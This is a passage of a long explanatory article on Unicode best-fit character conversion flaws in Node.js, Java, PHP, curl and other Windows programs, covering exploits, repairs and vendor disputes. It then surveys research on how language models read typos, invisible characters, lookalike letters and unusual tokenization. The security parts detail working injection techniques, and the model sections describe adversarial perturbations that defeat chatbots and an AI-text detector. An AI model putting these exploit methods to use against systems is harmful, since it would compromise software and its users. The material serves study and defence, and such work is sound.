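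Requests had the same fault. *Security Bugs in Practice*, an article by a Mozilla engineer, begins with a bug report about a program that requested `/café🐶` but reached `/café=6`. JavaScript stores the dog emoji as two 16-bit units, D83D and DC36. Only the lower byte of each was kept, and those bytes, 3D and 36, are the codes for = and 6. The é was unchanged because its code point is below 256 and fits in one byte.

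The engineer realized that this might affect Firefox Accounts, Mozilla's login service. Its public server sent requests to an internal server that held the account data. Most of these requests contained email addresses in hexadecimal, which is safe, but the request to delete an address contained it unencoded. Email addresses may include non-ASCII letters. In a test environment, the engineer registered a strange but valid address and then deleted it. When Node.js cut the characters to bytes, the internal server received two requests instead of one.

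The second request in the test was harmless. The engineer thought a real attacker might have used the method to reset another person's password, but Mozilla found no evidence that anyone had. Mozilla released a fix in just under 24 hours, partly because an intern had already written one as a cleanup.

Node.js's security team already knew about the behaviour. It had fixed the problem in version 10 but did not want to change older versions, because existing programs might depend on the behaviour. In November 2018, Node.js published the flaw as CVE-2018-12116 and repaired the older versions too. In *http*, bennofs (2018) replaced the check on request paths, which had rejected spaces and control characters (anything up to hexadecimal 20), with one that accepts only characters from 21 to FF. Since T leaves every character below 256 unchanged, this is the second of the four repairs, accepting only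 text that the conversion does not alter.

The repair is incomplete because Node.js checks the path only when a program creates a request. r3verii (2026) found that if the program changes the path afterwards, Node.js sends the new path without checking it. Seven popular libraries let other code change the path at that point. Node.js's security team does not consider this a vulnerability. It is a weaker case than the original flaw, since the application itself has to put a stranger's text into the path.

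Attackers and testers have since used the method more widely. PortSwigger's *Bypassing character blocklists with unicode overflows* (2025) reported that bug bounty hunters were actively using it. PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, added the method to one of its scanners. It also found that JavaScript's `fromCharCode` function does the same arithmetic at a larger size, keeping only 16 bits of a number.

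*Cast Attack* (Bai and Chen, April 2026) reported the fault across a wide range of Java software. Java programmers often convert a character to a byte with the expression `(byte) ch`, which discards the upper half of the character's code. One upload function did this to file names, so it changed 陪 (U+966A) to j, whose code is 6A. A firewall blocked uploads of `.jsp` files, which a Java server can run as programs, but it let through `1.陪sp`, which the server then saved as `1.jsp`.

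Bai and Chen tested a flaw in a Java mail library, CVE-2025-7962, with Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company. They set Confluence to accept new accounts only from one email domain, then registered an address that ended with that domain but had carefully chosen Chinese characters in the middle. Confluence checked the ending and accepted the address. The mail library then cut the characters to bytes, which included line endings, so the mail server stopped reading the recipient's address early and sent the confirmation message to an outside mailbox. Bai and Chen could then complete the registration.

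According to Bai and Chen, CVE-2025-41242 in the Spring web framework worked because the truncated characters spelled out an encoded dot in `%u` notation. Spring searched the path for `../` after the truncation, found only the encoded form and approved it. Jetty, the web server underneath, then decoded the dot, and the path led outside the permitted folder.

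## Repairs, and the dispute over who should make them

Developers can repair a program exposed to best-fit mapping in four ways. They can remove the conversion, accept only text that the conversion leaves unchanged, check the text after conversion, or pass the text so that it cannot be interpreted as syntax. Several developers of command-line tools removed the conversion, the only one of the four repairs that preserves every character the user typed.

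### Wide functions and wmain

A C program can avoid GetCommandLineA by starting with `wmain` instead of `main`. The start-up code then fetches the command line in UTF-16, splits it and passes `wmain` a list of wide strings. splitline suggested this to curl's developers in June 2024, in *Unicode-to-ASCII conversion on Windows can lead to argument injection and more*, along with the mingw-w64 compiler flag `-municode`, which selects the wide-string version of the start-up code.

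Renaming main to wmain is easy, but the arguments then have the type `wchar_t *` instead of `char *`, so the code that stores, compares or parses them has to change too. Tsai and Splitline call this work painful and error-prone. SQLite's developers avoided most of it when they repaired sqldiff. A short file, which Chromium (2025) includes in its copy of SQLite, supplies a wmain that converts each argument to UTF-8 and passes the list to the program's original main function, which has been renamed.

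PuTTY, a set of tools for logging in to remote machines, has parsed all its Windows command lines as Unicode since version 0.82. Tatham (2024), in *PuTTY 0.82 is released*, presented this as a way to use more characters in user names and file names, and did not mention security. The conversion still happens only when a user types a name containing these additional characters into PuTTY's settings window and saves the session. The name does not come back intact, because storing it properly would make the saved settings incompatible with older versions.

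The version-control program Subversion also adopted wmain, but its repair seems less complete than its developers described. kotkov, jun66j5 and rinrab (2024) changed 16 programs and wrote that Subversion now converts characters "without the 'best fit' mapping". Its command-line tools still take their arguments in the machine's code page, so a new function converts each argument to that code page after the runtime splits the command line. In the patch published with Apache Subversion's *Subversion command line argument injection on Windows platforms*, this function calls WideCharToMultiByte with its flags set to 0, which leaves best-fit mapping on.

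The patch does stop argument splitting, because it reverses the order of two steps. If *a* is the caller's list of arguments and T is the conversion, the old program computed

split(T(escape(*a*))),

and the patched one computes

T(split(escape(*a*))) = T(*a*),

with T applied to each argument separately. The number of arguments is now always right, since a quotation mark that appears after the split has no grammatical role. But the text of an argument can still change. On code page 1252, an argument that begins with a typographic hyphen (U+2010) would still reach Subversion's option parser with an ordinary hyphen at the front, and Ā in a file name would still become A.

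### XZ Utils and the UTF-8 manifest

A program can also keep using the ANSI functions and set UTF-8 as its own code page. The setting, called activeCodePage, goes in the program's manifest, a piece of XML that Windows reads when the program starts.

XZ Utils used this setting to fix CVE-2024-47611. The flaw affected only tools built as native Windows programs, in version 5.6.2 and earlier. Builds for Cygwin and the similar MSYS2 were unaffected, as was liblzma, the library other programs use for the same compression. Version 5.6.3 sets the process code page to UTF-8, and the developers made the same change in the older 5.4 and 5.2 branches.

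In version 5.6.2 on an English machine, a fullwidth quotation mark (U+FF02) in a file name became the single byte 0x22, an ordinary quotation mark, before the runtime split the command line. In version 5.6.3 it becomes the three bytes EF BC 82. UTF-8 uses only bytes of 0x80 and above for characters outside ASCII, so none of the three can be a quotation mark, a backslash or a hyphen. The runtime therefore doesn't split the name, and the program receives it unchanged.

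This works only on Windows 10 version 1903 or later. The same program will start on an older system but, according to XZ Utils, remains vulnerable there. Microsoft tells developers who support older versions to handle the old code pages as before, so the manifest alone is not enough for them.

A smaller problem remains on new systems too. UTF-16 writes each code point above U+FFFF as a pair of units called surrogates, from the range D800 to DFFF. Windows allows file names that contain an unpaired surrogate, which is invalid Unicode and has no representation in UTF-8. The conversion replaces each unpaired surrogate with U+FFFD, the standard replacement character. There are 2,048 surrogates, so 2,049 different inputs, including U+FFFD itself, give the same output. If two file names differ only in an unpaired surrogate, XZ Utils receives the same name for both. U+FFFD is not a metacharacter,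 so this cannot split an argument, but a program may be unable to open a file or may open the wrong one.

WTF-8, an extension of UTF-8 that can represent unpaired surrogates, avoids the loss. The command-line parser in *The wild west of Windows command line parsing* uses it. The manifest has no option for WTF-8, so a program has to fetch the wide command line and do the conversion itself.

Changing the code page also affects other text that a program handles. XZ Utils can read file names from a list, which must now be in UTF-8 on new systems, so a list saved in the old code page may no longer work. Programs built with mingw-w64 and MSVCRT, the older of Microsoft's two C runtimes, do not display messages with non-ASCII characters properly under UTF-8. XZ Utils therefore recommends UCRT, the newer runtime. Graphical programs have another problem because GDI, an old Windows component for drawing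 text, uses the system-wide code page regardless of the manifest setting.

### Refusing text that would change

A program that must keep its code page can refuse text that does not fit in it. Collin, who maintains XZ Utils, wrote a version of this repair for the start-up code of mingw-w64, so that it would protect every program built with those tools:

1. The start-up code gets the arguments as wide strings, which the runtime has already split.
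2. It converts each one with WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS and checks whether the function had to use the default character.
3. If any argument fails, it prints an error and ends the program with exit code 255. The program's main function never runs.
4. Otherwise it passes the converted list to main.

This is stricter than Subversion's patch, because main receives either the exact text or nothing. It works on old versions of Windows and also blocks unpaired surrogates, so Collin considered it useful even for programs with a UTF-8 manifest. Collin argued that most programs lose little by stopping, since a file name changed in conversion is useless to them.

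The problem is worst when a program expands wildcards. If somebody runs a program on `*.txt`, the runtime replaces the pattern with the names of all matching files, and a single name containing a character outside the code page then prevents the program from starting. Anyone who can put a file in the folder could therefore stop the program from processing anything in it. Wildcards were also dangerous before the repair. Collin noted that best-fit mapping could turn an argument into the address of a network share, and expanding a wildcard in it would make the machine contact that share before `main` started.

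Liu withdrew the change from mingw-w64 in *Revert "crt"*, giving only a link to the project's mailing list as explanation. A test program that Collin (2025) posted during the later discussion reads a variable, `_argv_is_unsafe`. The name suggests a milder design, in which the program starts as usual and can check whether its arguments are reliable. This would protect only programs whose developers know to check the variable.

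Java's developers also turned best-fit mapping off but let the program continue. Sato, in *Disable "best-fit" mapping on Windows command line*, illustrates the change with one argument, `He said, ＂Hello World!＂ to the world.`, in which the quotation marks are fullwidth. On code page 1252 the results are:

| Java launcher | Arguments received |
|---|---|
| Before the change | `He said, Hello` and `World! to the world.` |
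| After the change | `He said, ?Hello World!? to the world.` |

The argument stays in one piece, but the text is still wrong, and Java does not report an error. Question marks are also wildcards in file searches. Sato accepted a small risk that some application depends on the old behaviour, reasoning that expecting it is "inherently incorrect". The change appeared in JDK 24, and Java's developers later added it to versions 21, 17, 11 and 8, which many organizations still run. The change did not cover the environment variable JDK_JAVA_OPTIONS, which users can set to give the launcher more arguments. Sato reported that gap in *Disable "best-fit" mapping on Windows environment variables*, and JDK 25 closed it.

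### Checking the converted text

Checking the converted text in a validator requires knowing the consumer's code page, and Microsoft warns that the system code page can change even on a single computer. The activeCodePage setting makes this harder, because it lets two programs on one machine use different code pages. For example, a validator might be made safer with a UTF-8 manifest and then start an ordinary program on an English machine. If the validator checks the text by converting it with its own code page, the check is useless, because the fullwidth quotation marks will stay intact in the validator but the program will receive plain ones.

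Even a correct record of each program's code page can go out of date. For example, upgrading XZ Utils from 5.6.2 to 5.6.3 changes the conversion without changing how anyone calls the tools. PHP used this repair against CVE-2024-4577. The repair was easier there because php-cgi converted the text in the same process that would act on it, but the check still missed a configuration.

A validator could instead check every code page and reject any character that becomes a metacharacter on at least one of them. This is feasible because Tsai and Splitline list 14 pages and Microsoft publishes their tables. But the validator would then reject yen signs, soft hyphens and fullwidth quotation marks even on machines that handle them correctly. It would also still miss words that the conversion changes, such as "àdmin". Where users can manage without other characters, accepting only ASCII is simpler and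 prevents both new metacharacters and changed words.

### Separating text from commands

Parameterized queries prevent a database from treating a value as part of a command. The program sends a command with placeholders and supplies the values separately. The database parses the command before it inserts any value, so an apostrophe in a value cannot end a quoted string, whether a visitor typed it or a conversion produced it. This protection lasts only while the value stays separate from the command, and it did not stay separate in the two SQL Server examples described earlier.

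Windows has no full equivalent for command lines, since every caller has to join its arguments into a single string.

A caller can sometimes get part of the same protection:

- Some programs accept data through a file or their standard input. XZ Utils can take file names from a list with its `--files` and `--files0` options, and a quotation mark in the list has no effect on the command line.
- Many programs from UNIX-like systems treat a bare `--` as the end of their options. If a stranger's text comes after it, splitting can still produce extra file names but no extra options.
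- A caller can choose a plain ASCII name itself, give that to the program, and rename the result afterwards.

None of these repairs works everywhere. The `--` marker does not help when the text is the value of an option, as with the archive name that elFinder gives to tar. ElFinder could let tar write to a temporary name, but it would still have to give tar the names of the files to pack.

### Fourteen reports

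Tsai and Splitline reported problems in 14 products between May and August 2024 and published the results in January 2025. Four had received CVE numbers, and the researchers marked five as "Won't Fix". The last column adds later repairs and other details.

| Program | Reported in 2024 | Status in January 2025 | Repair or other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP (php-cgi) | 7 May | CVE-2024-4577 | Fixed in June 2024, revised in 8.3.12 |
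| curl, official build | 13 June | Won't fix | No repair known |
| Subversion | 13 June | CVE-2024-45720 | Fixed in 1.14.4 |
| Microsoft's tar | 16 June | Won't fix | No repair known |
| Microsoft Excel | 19 June | CVE-2024-49026 | Microsoft accepted the report in July 2024 |
| Microsoft's rasphone | 19 June | Won't fix | No repair known |
| Java | 19 June | Fix pending | Fixed in JDK 24 and older versions |
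| Perl | 19 June | Won't fix | No repair known |
| Perforce (p4) | 15 July | CVE-2024-8067 | Fixed in 2024.1 Patch 2 |
| PostgreSQL (psql) | 5 August | Won't fix | No repair known |
| PuTTY (plink) | 8 August | Fixed | 0.82 parses command lines as Unicode |
| OpenSSL | 19 August | Other | An optional setting prevents splitting |
| wkhtmltopdf | 19 August | End of life | No repair expected |
| GNU Wget | 19 August | No reply | No repair known |

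Java is the only entry whose status is known to have changed between January 2025 and late 2026. The list is an incomplete record of the research because it omits XZ Utils, which got a CVE number and a fix.

OpenSSL, the encryption toolkit, already had a setting that works as a repair, though its developers had added it to correct how text was displayed. If a user sets the environment variable OPENSSL_WIN32_UTF8, the program reads its arguments as wide text. Few people who start openssl.exe from another program know that they need this setting. Without it, a passphrase can be enough for an attack. Tsai and Splitline put fullwidth quotation marks in a passphrase and added an option that makes OpenSSL load a code module from a server they chose.

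Perl's maintainers publish no ready-made Windows version, and the two common ones, Strawberry Perl and ActiveState Perl, come from other groups. The maintainers told the researchers that the conversion problem seemed "more like a Microsoft bug than a Perl bug". They had known for years that Perl's use of ANSI functions caused trouble with Unicode. tonycoz, in *[meta] Win32 Unicode support*, says the work needed covers command lines, file names, environment variables, starting other programs and many bundled modules. The proposal would make the new behaviour optional, so existing scripts would keep working but stay exposed until somebody switched it on.

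The official severity scores reflect how unsettled the question of blame was. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-8067* (2024) lists two scores for Perforce's version-control client, 5.8 and 9.4. The 5.8 is based on a newer version of the scale and is for an attacker who already has an account on the machine. The 9.4 is for a stranger on the network, so it includes the risk from any other program that might pass the stranger's text to Perforce.

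### Microsoft, curl and the callers

Tsai and Splitline reported three cases to Microsoft, which at first closed all of them and later accepted only the Excel flaw. They resent the tar report through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in August 2024, and told Microsoft in November that they would present it at Black Hat Europe. They say Microsoft answered neither message.

Microsoft rejected a report because the attack required an unrelated application to insert untrusted input into a command line. It wrote that this "in itself is a vulnerability" and that a technique for exploiting it does not qualify as another one. Other opponents told the researchers that developers should avoid the practice altogether, even with proper escaping. Readers had made a similar argument against *SQL Smuggling* in 2008, when they blamed the application's filters and not the conversion behind them.

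Curl's author also denied responsibility but blamed Windows, calling the conversion a Windows "feature" and saying that "curl is a victim here, not the responsible party". He was willing to consider a mitigation but thought the problem too hard to solve soon, and the project closed the report as not applicable. PostgreSQL's developers said the flaw was not a PostgreSQL vulnerability, and one of them asked Microsoft's staff whether Windows offered a better solution.

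Tsai and Splitline answered that applications can hardly avoid passing on text from users, and that the calling applications in their examples had escaped it correctly. They also doubted that the developers of the receiving programs were clearly at fault, since the compiler had inserted the call to the ANSI function. Some projects publish only source code, and volunteers elsewhere compile the program that people run.

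Microsoft's argument is hard to reconcile with its own guidance. It publishes exact rules for how a C program splits its command line, and has explained how to escape arbitrary text under those rules. This advice would be pointless if putting such text on a command line were always a vulnerability. Python follows the rules, and the result is unsafe only because Microsoft's runtime applies them after the conversion. No careless application is involved in the Excel case, because Windows itself puts the file's name on the command line. That may be why Microsoft accepted that case, though it did not give this reason.

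Curl's author has a good case about the origin of the problem, but curl itself can also be repaired. Microsoft's own version, which ships with Windows, uses wmain and is not vulnerable. The repair is easier for Microsoft, which maintains its copy for one system, than for the curl project, whose code has to run on many.

Collin's argument for repairing the toolchain seems the strongest. Many programs have the same flaw for the same reason, and their developers would otherwise each have to find and fix it. Microsoft could make its runtime split the wide command line before converting the arguments, as Subversion does. Converted characters would then no longer split arguments in programs that use the updated runtime, without changes to their source code. Conversion could still change file names or produce a new hyphen at the start of an argument, and programs that relied on the old splitting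 would break. Java's developers judged that such programs would be rare.

### The warning on GetCommandLineA and the default code page

CERT/CC's involvement led Microsoft, after several months, to add its warning about wrong files and misread options to the documentation page for GetCommandLineA.

Tsai and Splitline complained that Microsoft had put the warning only on this page, when other ANSI functions need it too. The functions that return environment variables and folder names convert text the same way, and the earlier attacks on Perl, PHP and d8 exploited them. Programmers who write an ordinary main function need the warning most but can easily miss it, because they never call GetCommandLineA and have no reason to look it up. The page also contradicts the warning's purpose by still advising programmers to pass the function's result to CommandLineToArgvW, which expects wide text.

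Tsai and Splitline expect similar flaws to keep appearing until Microsoft makes UTF-8 the default in every edition of Windows. Windows has a setting that makes UTF-8 the default for a whole machine, but as of March 2026 Microsoft still labelled it "Beta", and users have to turn it on in the administrative language settings and restart. The researchers suggest the setting to users but caution that its side effects are uncertain.

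Microsoft has removed one obstacle to a UTF-8 default by letting programs that fail under UTF-8 opt out. According to Microsoft's *The activeCodePage manifest element can be used for more than just setting* (2022), a program on Windows 11 can use its manifest to select a particular language's code page, or "Legacy", which gives it the system's old code page, or page 1252 if the system uses UTF-8. Programs that opt out would keep best-fit mapping even on a machine whose owner had turned UTF-8 on.

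By late 2026 the default had not changed, and the choice was still up to each developer. In July, Herb Sutter asked the C++ committee's Unicode group to help a team that wanted to use UTF-8 throughout its code but had run into limits in both the C++ standard library and the Windows functions. Tony (2026) replied by asking whether there wasn't now a compiler or manifest setting that made a program use UTF-8, an option Microsoft had introduced seven years earlier.

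## How language models read misspelled and lookalike text

Windows replaces a character by looking it up in a table. A language model normally receives an odd character unchanged, but it may still answer as if the character were the plain one. *Recovery* here means that a model treats altered text as the plain text it stands for, without being told to. Whether this happens depends on the model, the kind of change and the surrounding text, so researchers have to measure it rather than look it up.

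### Typos

People can read words whose inner letters are out of order, an effect popularly called typoglycemia. In 2023, Cao and colleagues showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could restore such text even after extreme scrambling. *Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this early work only compared inputs with outputs, so it did not explain how the model restored the text.

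Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to supply the word for a dictionary definition, such as *cygnet* for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the words that mattered most to the answer, which could produce "a youneg s5wan".

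A single typo lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters still scored 93% and 95%. Accuracy fell further with more typos, but the larger models still scored higher. These figures are hard to apply to everyday use because the typos hit the most important words of a very short text, which makes the test harder, while the definitions were the ones each model answered most confidently, which makes it easier.

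### Invisible characters after every letter

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) altered text much more heavily in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. To stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, they put invisible characters called variation selectors after every letter, space and punctuation mark. A person sees the normal question, but the model receives at least as much noise as text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The DeepSeek model and both Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

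| Model | Plain text | One selector per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Models differ greatly in how well they read altered text. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as the others on plain text but failed almost completely on altered text, so a good score on ordinary problems is a poor guide to how well a model can recover the original wording.

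Models handled regular noise better than varied noise. In one test, Qwen3-30B answered 67.1% of the problems correctly when the same selector appeared throughout, but 2.2% when the selectors were chosen at random from all 256. Visible noise usually did more harm than invisible noise. Adding one letter A per character was especially harmful, leaving accuracy at 3.2%, because the tokenizer often merged the added letter with its neighbours. This unusually large effect disappeared when Zhuo and colleagues forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate.

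Some of the recovery is visible in the output, because a model may write out a cleaned copy of the question before solving it. Without its longer reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B did this in 67.3% of its responses to text with one selector per character, and Llama 3.1 70B in only 5%. When its copy was accurate, Qwen3-30B answered correctly 93% of the time, though easy questions may be easier both to copy and to solve. The copying itself seems to help, since an instruction to remove the meaningless characters raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

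The models did not seem to follow a rule such as "skip every second character". They wrote the cleaned text in whole words or word pieces, not letter by letter. A rule would also work equally well on a long text, but accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2% when the researchers put a long, irrelevant passage before each problem and altered that too. When the text was left unaltered, adding the passage made almost no difference. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model mostly recovers the meaning internally before it writes anything, though they say their evidence for how it does so is limited.

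### Lookalike digits in textbook problems

Lookalike characters add no noise, since each one replaces a real character. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried them as another way to discourage cheating. They first replaced nearly every character in a standard question about whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. People found the result difficult to read, but ChatGPT and Gemini answered it correctly.

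Alexander and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the question many times in training, so they looked for a change that would make it a different question and hid that change in a lookalike character. Digits worked best. In one well-known puzzle, the solver must measure 4 gallons using a full 8-gallon jug of water and empty jugs of 5 and 3 gallons. When a lookalike of 6 replaced the 8, Gemini still began with an 8-gallon jug. The altered puzzle can be solved in three pours, fewer than the original needs, so a teacher could tell which version a student had solved.

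Another problem was to find a formula for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, up to 1/2ⁿ. The researchers replaced the first 1 with a character that looks like 7, which changes the answer from 1 − 1/2ⁿ to 4 − 1/2ⁿ. ChatGPT remarked that some symbols had not displayed correctly, called the series very standard and solved the original problem. When the same character replaced every 1, ChatGPT misread it as π but solved the problem consistently with π in each place.

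This method eventually misled ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 text-only questions in the main test. It took an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini, with about three altered characters each time. These figures don't show how often lookalikes fool a model in general, because the researchers chose characters that the models had already failed to identify and kept trying until an answer was wrong. They also report a minimum of zero altered characters, so at least one question must have misled each model without any lookalikes.

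### Vertical text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations*, rearranged text without changing any characters. They wrote a few important words of a sentence vertically, one letter per line, and left the rest horizontal. Li and colleagues say people can read this easily because they see the page. A model receives a string that runs along each line in turn. If *nice* and *cool* stand in two columns of the same sentence, the string contains their first letters, then their second letters, and so on: n, c, i, o, c, o, e, l, with spaces and other words in between.

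The researchers tested twelve models on five tasks, each with two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. These are the results for GPT-4o, in per cent:

| Task | Plain | Vertical | Vertical, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95 | 68 | 71 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 90 | 65 | 66 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 87 | 47 | 52 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 90 | 70 | 74 |
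| Is the comment toxic? | 91 | 60 | 66 |

The other eleven models did about equally badly, and the larger ones were not clearly better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped, but examples with a carefully written analysis did help.

The errors suggest that the models often ignored the vertical words and classified the remaining text. In one comparison on film reviews, vertical words reduced the share of negative reviews that a model correctly identified from 91% to 24%, but the share of positive ones fell only from 93% to 85%. One review called a film's choices "contrived and artificial". When those words were written vertically, they appeared in the model's reasoning as "c" and "a", and the model classified the review as positive.

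All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### The word *table* with a Cyrillic letter

These experiments alter text in ways that also change its tokens, which are the only form in which the model receives the text. Most models use byte-pair encoding to produce tokens, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in two stages. To build the tokenizer, software splits a large body of text into bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats the merging many times. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

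A toy tokenizer with five merges is enough to follow one word:

1. t + a → ta
2. D0 + B0 → а (the Cyrillic letter)
3. b + l → bl
4. bl + e → ble
5. ta + ble → table

The Cyrillic а (U+0430) looks just like the Latin a (U+0061) in most fonts, but UTF-8 encodes the Latin letter as one byte, 61, and the Cyrillic letter as two, D0 B0.

| Stage | *table* with Latin a | *tаble* with Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
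| Bytes | 74 61 62 6C 65 | 74 D0 B0 62 6C 65 |
| After merge 1 | ta, b, l, e | no merge |
| After merge 2 | no merge | t, а, b, l, e |
| After merges 3 and 4 | ta, ble | t, а, ble |
| After merge 5 | table | no merge |

The plain word is a single token, while the altered word is three, none of which is the token for *table*. A real tokenizer has far more merges and may split the altered word differently, but it still cannot produce the token for *table*, because that token contains the byte 61 and the altered word does not.

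The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training sets these numbers according to how people use the token in text, not how its letters look, so the model's input lacks the resemblance that would fool a human reader. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives the change from common tokens to rare ones as a likely reason why a detector of AI-written text missed 41% of samples after lookalikes replaced a fifth of their characters.

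### Changing only the tokens

The Cyrillic letter changes both the characters and the tokens. Researchers can measure the harm from the token change alone by giving a model the correct characters split into unusual tokens, such as *t*, *a* and *ble* for *table*.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they chose the pieces at random, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal score, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. With one token per character, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

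Zhuo and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-30B, which they also tested with invisible characters. With its longer reasoning mode off, the model scored 94.1% on normal text, 91.4% with one token per character, and 43.4% with one variation selector after each character. Splitting up the words therefore accounts for about 3 of the 51 points lost, and the added characters account for nearly all the rest.

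Zheng and colleagues also found that models confuse unusual tokenization with misspelling. Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated oddly tokenized words 92% of the time. But when given two words, one misspelled and the other only oddly tokenized, it identified the misspelled one 55.8% of the time, hardly better than chance.

A model that understands oddly tokenized text must also answer it in normal language. Models not yet trained on instructions and responses often failed to do this. They produced words such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although their answers sometimes still fitted the question. Zheng and colleagues explain that such a model continues text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent mistakes. Instruction training uses markers to separate the user's text from the answer, so the model no longer has to match the user's style. When the researchers removed these markers from the training,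 the benefit disappeared, which supports their explanation.

Most of this work is in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the random-pieces test in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Llama's loss is almost twice what Zheng and colleagues measured in English, although the two groups used different benchmarks. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Extra training on varied tokenizations reduced the loss, even when the training text was only in English.

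### How a model assembles a word from its pieces

A model passes the numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each token separately. The last token of a word is therefore the first place where information from all the word's tokens can be combined. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues named this process "de-tokenization" in 2022.

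In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B internally reassembles words that have been split up. They took words that are normally one token and split them into two to five pieces. After each of the model's 32 layers, they compared its vector for the last piece with the embeddings of every token in its vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, the original word was the closest match in at least one layer.

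When two letters in a word were swapped, or one was deleted or added, the closest match was the correctly spelled word in only about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in 66% of cases at at least one layer. Typos are thus much harder for the model than unusual splits, but it still often arrives at something close to the correct word.

A close match shows that the information is there, but not which part of the model put it there. To find out which part did, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, copied numbers from one run of a model into another. They used pairs of split words that shared a piece, such as *poor* (*po* + *or*) and *error* (*err* + *or*). Llama 2 7B assembles *poor* well but *error* badly.

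1. They ran the model on both words and saved the output of every attention and feed-forward step.
2. They ran *err* + *or* again, but replaced one step's output at *or* with the output from *po* + *or*.
3. They let the model finish and measured how far its numbers had moved towards those for *poor*.

Across such pairs, replacing the attention output in one early layer moved the result an average of 53% of the way, more than any other single replacement. In pairs that shared their first piece, such as *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*, the same replacement moved it only 1% of the way, while replacing the feed-forward output in that layer moved it 53%. Attention thus carries a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models, though in some of them the process took up to ten layers.

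A model can also fail to assemble the pieces of a correctly spelled word. When *advanced* is split into *ad* + *vanced*, the model continues much as it would after the whole word, with words such as "technology". When the split is *advance* + *d*, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*.

These results suggest that when a model reads *t*, *а* and *ble*, attention brings information about the first two tokens to *ble*, and the feed-forward networks turn the combination into something close to *table*. This is an inference, because Kaplan and colleagues used ordinary typos, and Busigin and Pinter changed no characters. ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to Alexander and colleagues show that models can recover words written with lookalikes, but not that they do it this way.

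### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for parts of a model that specialize in typos. They compared the activity of individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks, on three versions of each definition: a plain one, one with a typo, and one spelled correctly but split into as many tokens as the typo version. The third version separated the effect of the typo from that of the extra tokens. They called the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to the typo version "typo neurons".

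They then switched these neurons off in Gemma 2 and repeated the quiz. Switching off the same number of random neurons cost at most 2 percentage points. The typo neurons mattered more:

| Version of Gemma 2 | Accuracy lost on plain text | Accuracy lost on text with one typo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 16 points | 13 points |
| 9 billion | 7 points | 3 points |
| 27 billion | 4 points | 4 points |

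Switching these neurons off did no more harm to text with typos than to plain text in any of the three versions, which suggests that repairing typos is not their main job. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons also help to process grammar or word structure in general. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt. The name "typo neurons" therefore describes when these neurons are active, not what they do.

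Each layer's attention consists of parallel units called heads, and the evidence that some of them specialize in typos is weaker still. In the two larger versions of Gemma 2, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the "typo heads". In the largest version, accuracy on text with a typo fell from 95% to 67% with the typo heads off, and to 33% with random heads off.

### Letters and context

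Tsuji and colleagues think that a model works out a garbled word partly from the rest of the sentence, because they found many typo neurons in the middle layers, which other researchers associate with wider context. Wang and colleagues tested this idea more directly by removing the context.

Wang and colleagues scrambled long words in three Llama models and replaced some or all of the other words with underscores. They measured recovery by the similarity between the model's representations of the scrambled word and the original, where 1 means a perfect match. By the last layer, similarity came close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference at either level of scrambling. They conclude that the models rely on the letters and, unlike people, do not turn to context when the letters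 become less helpful.

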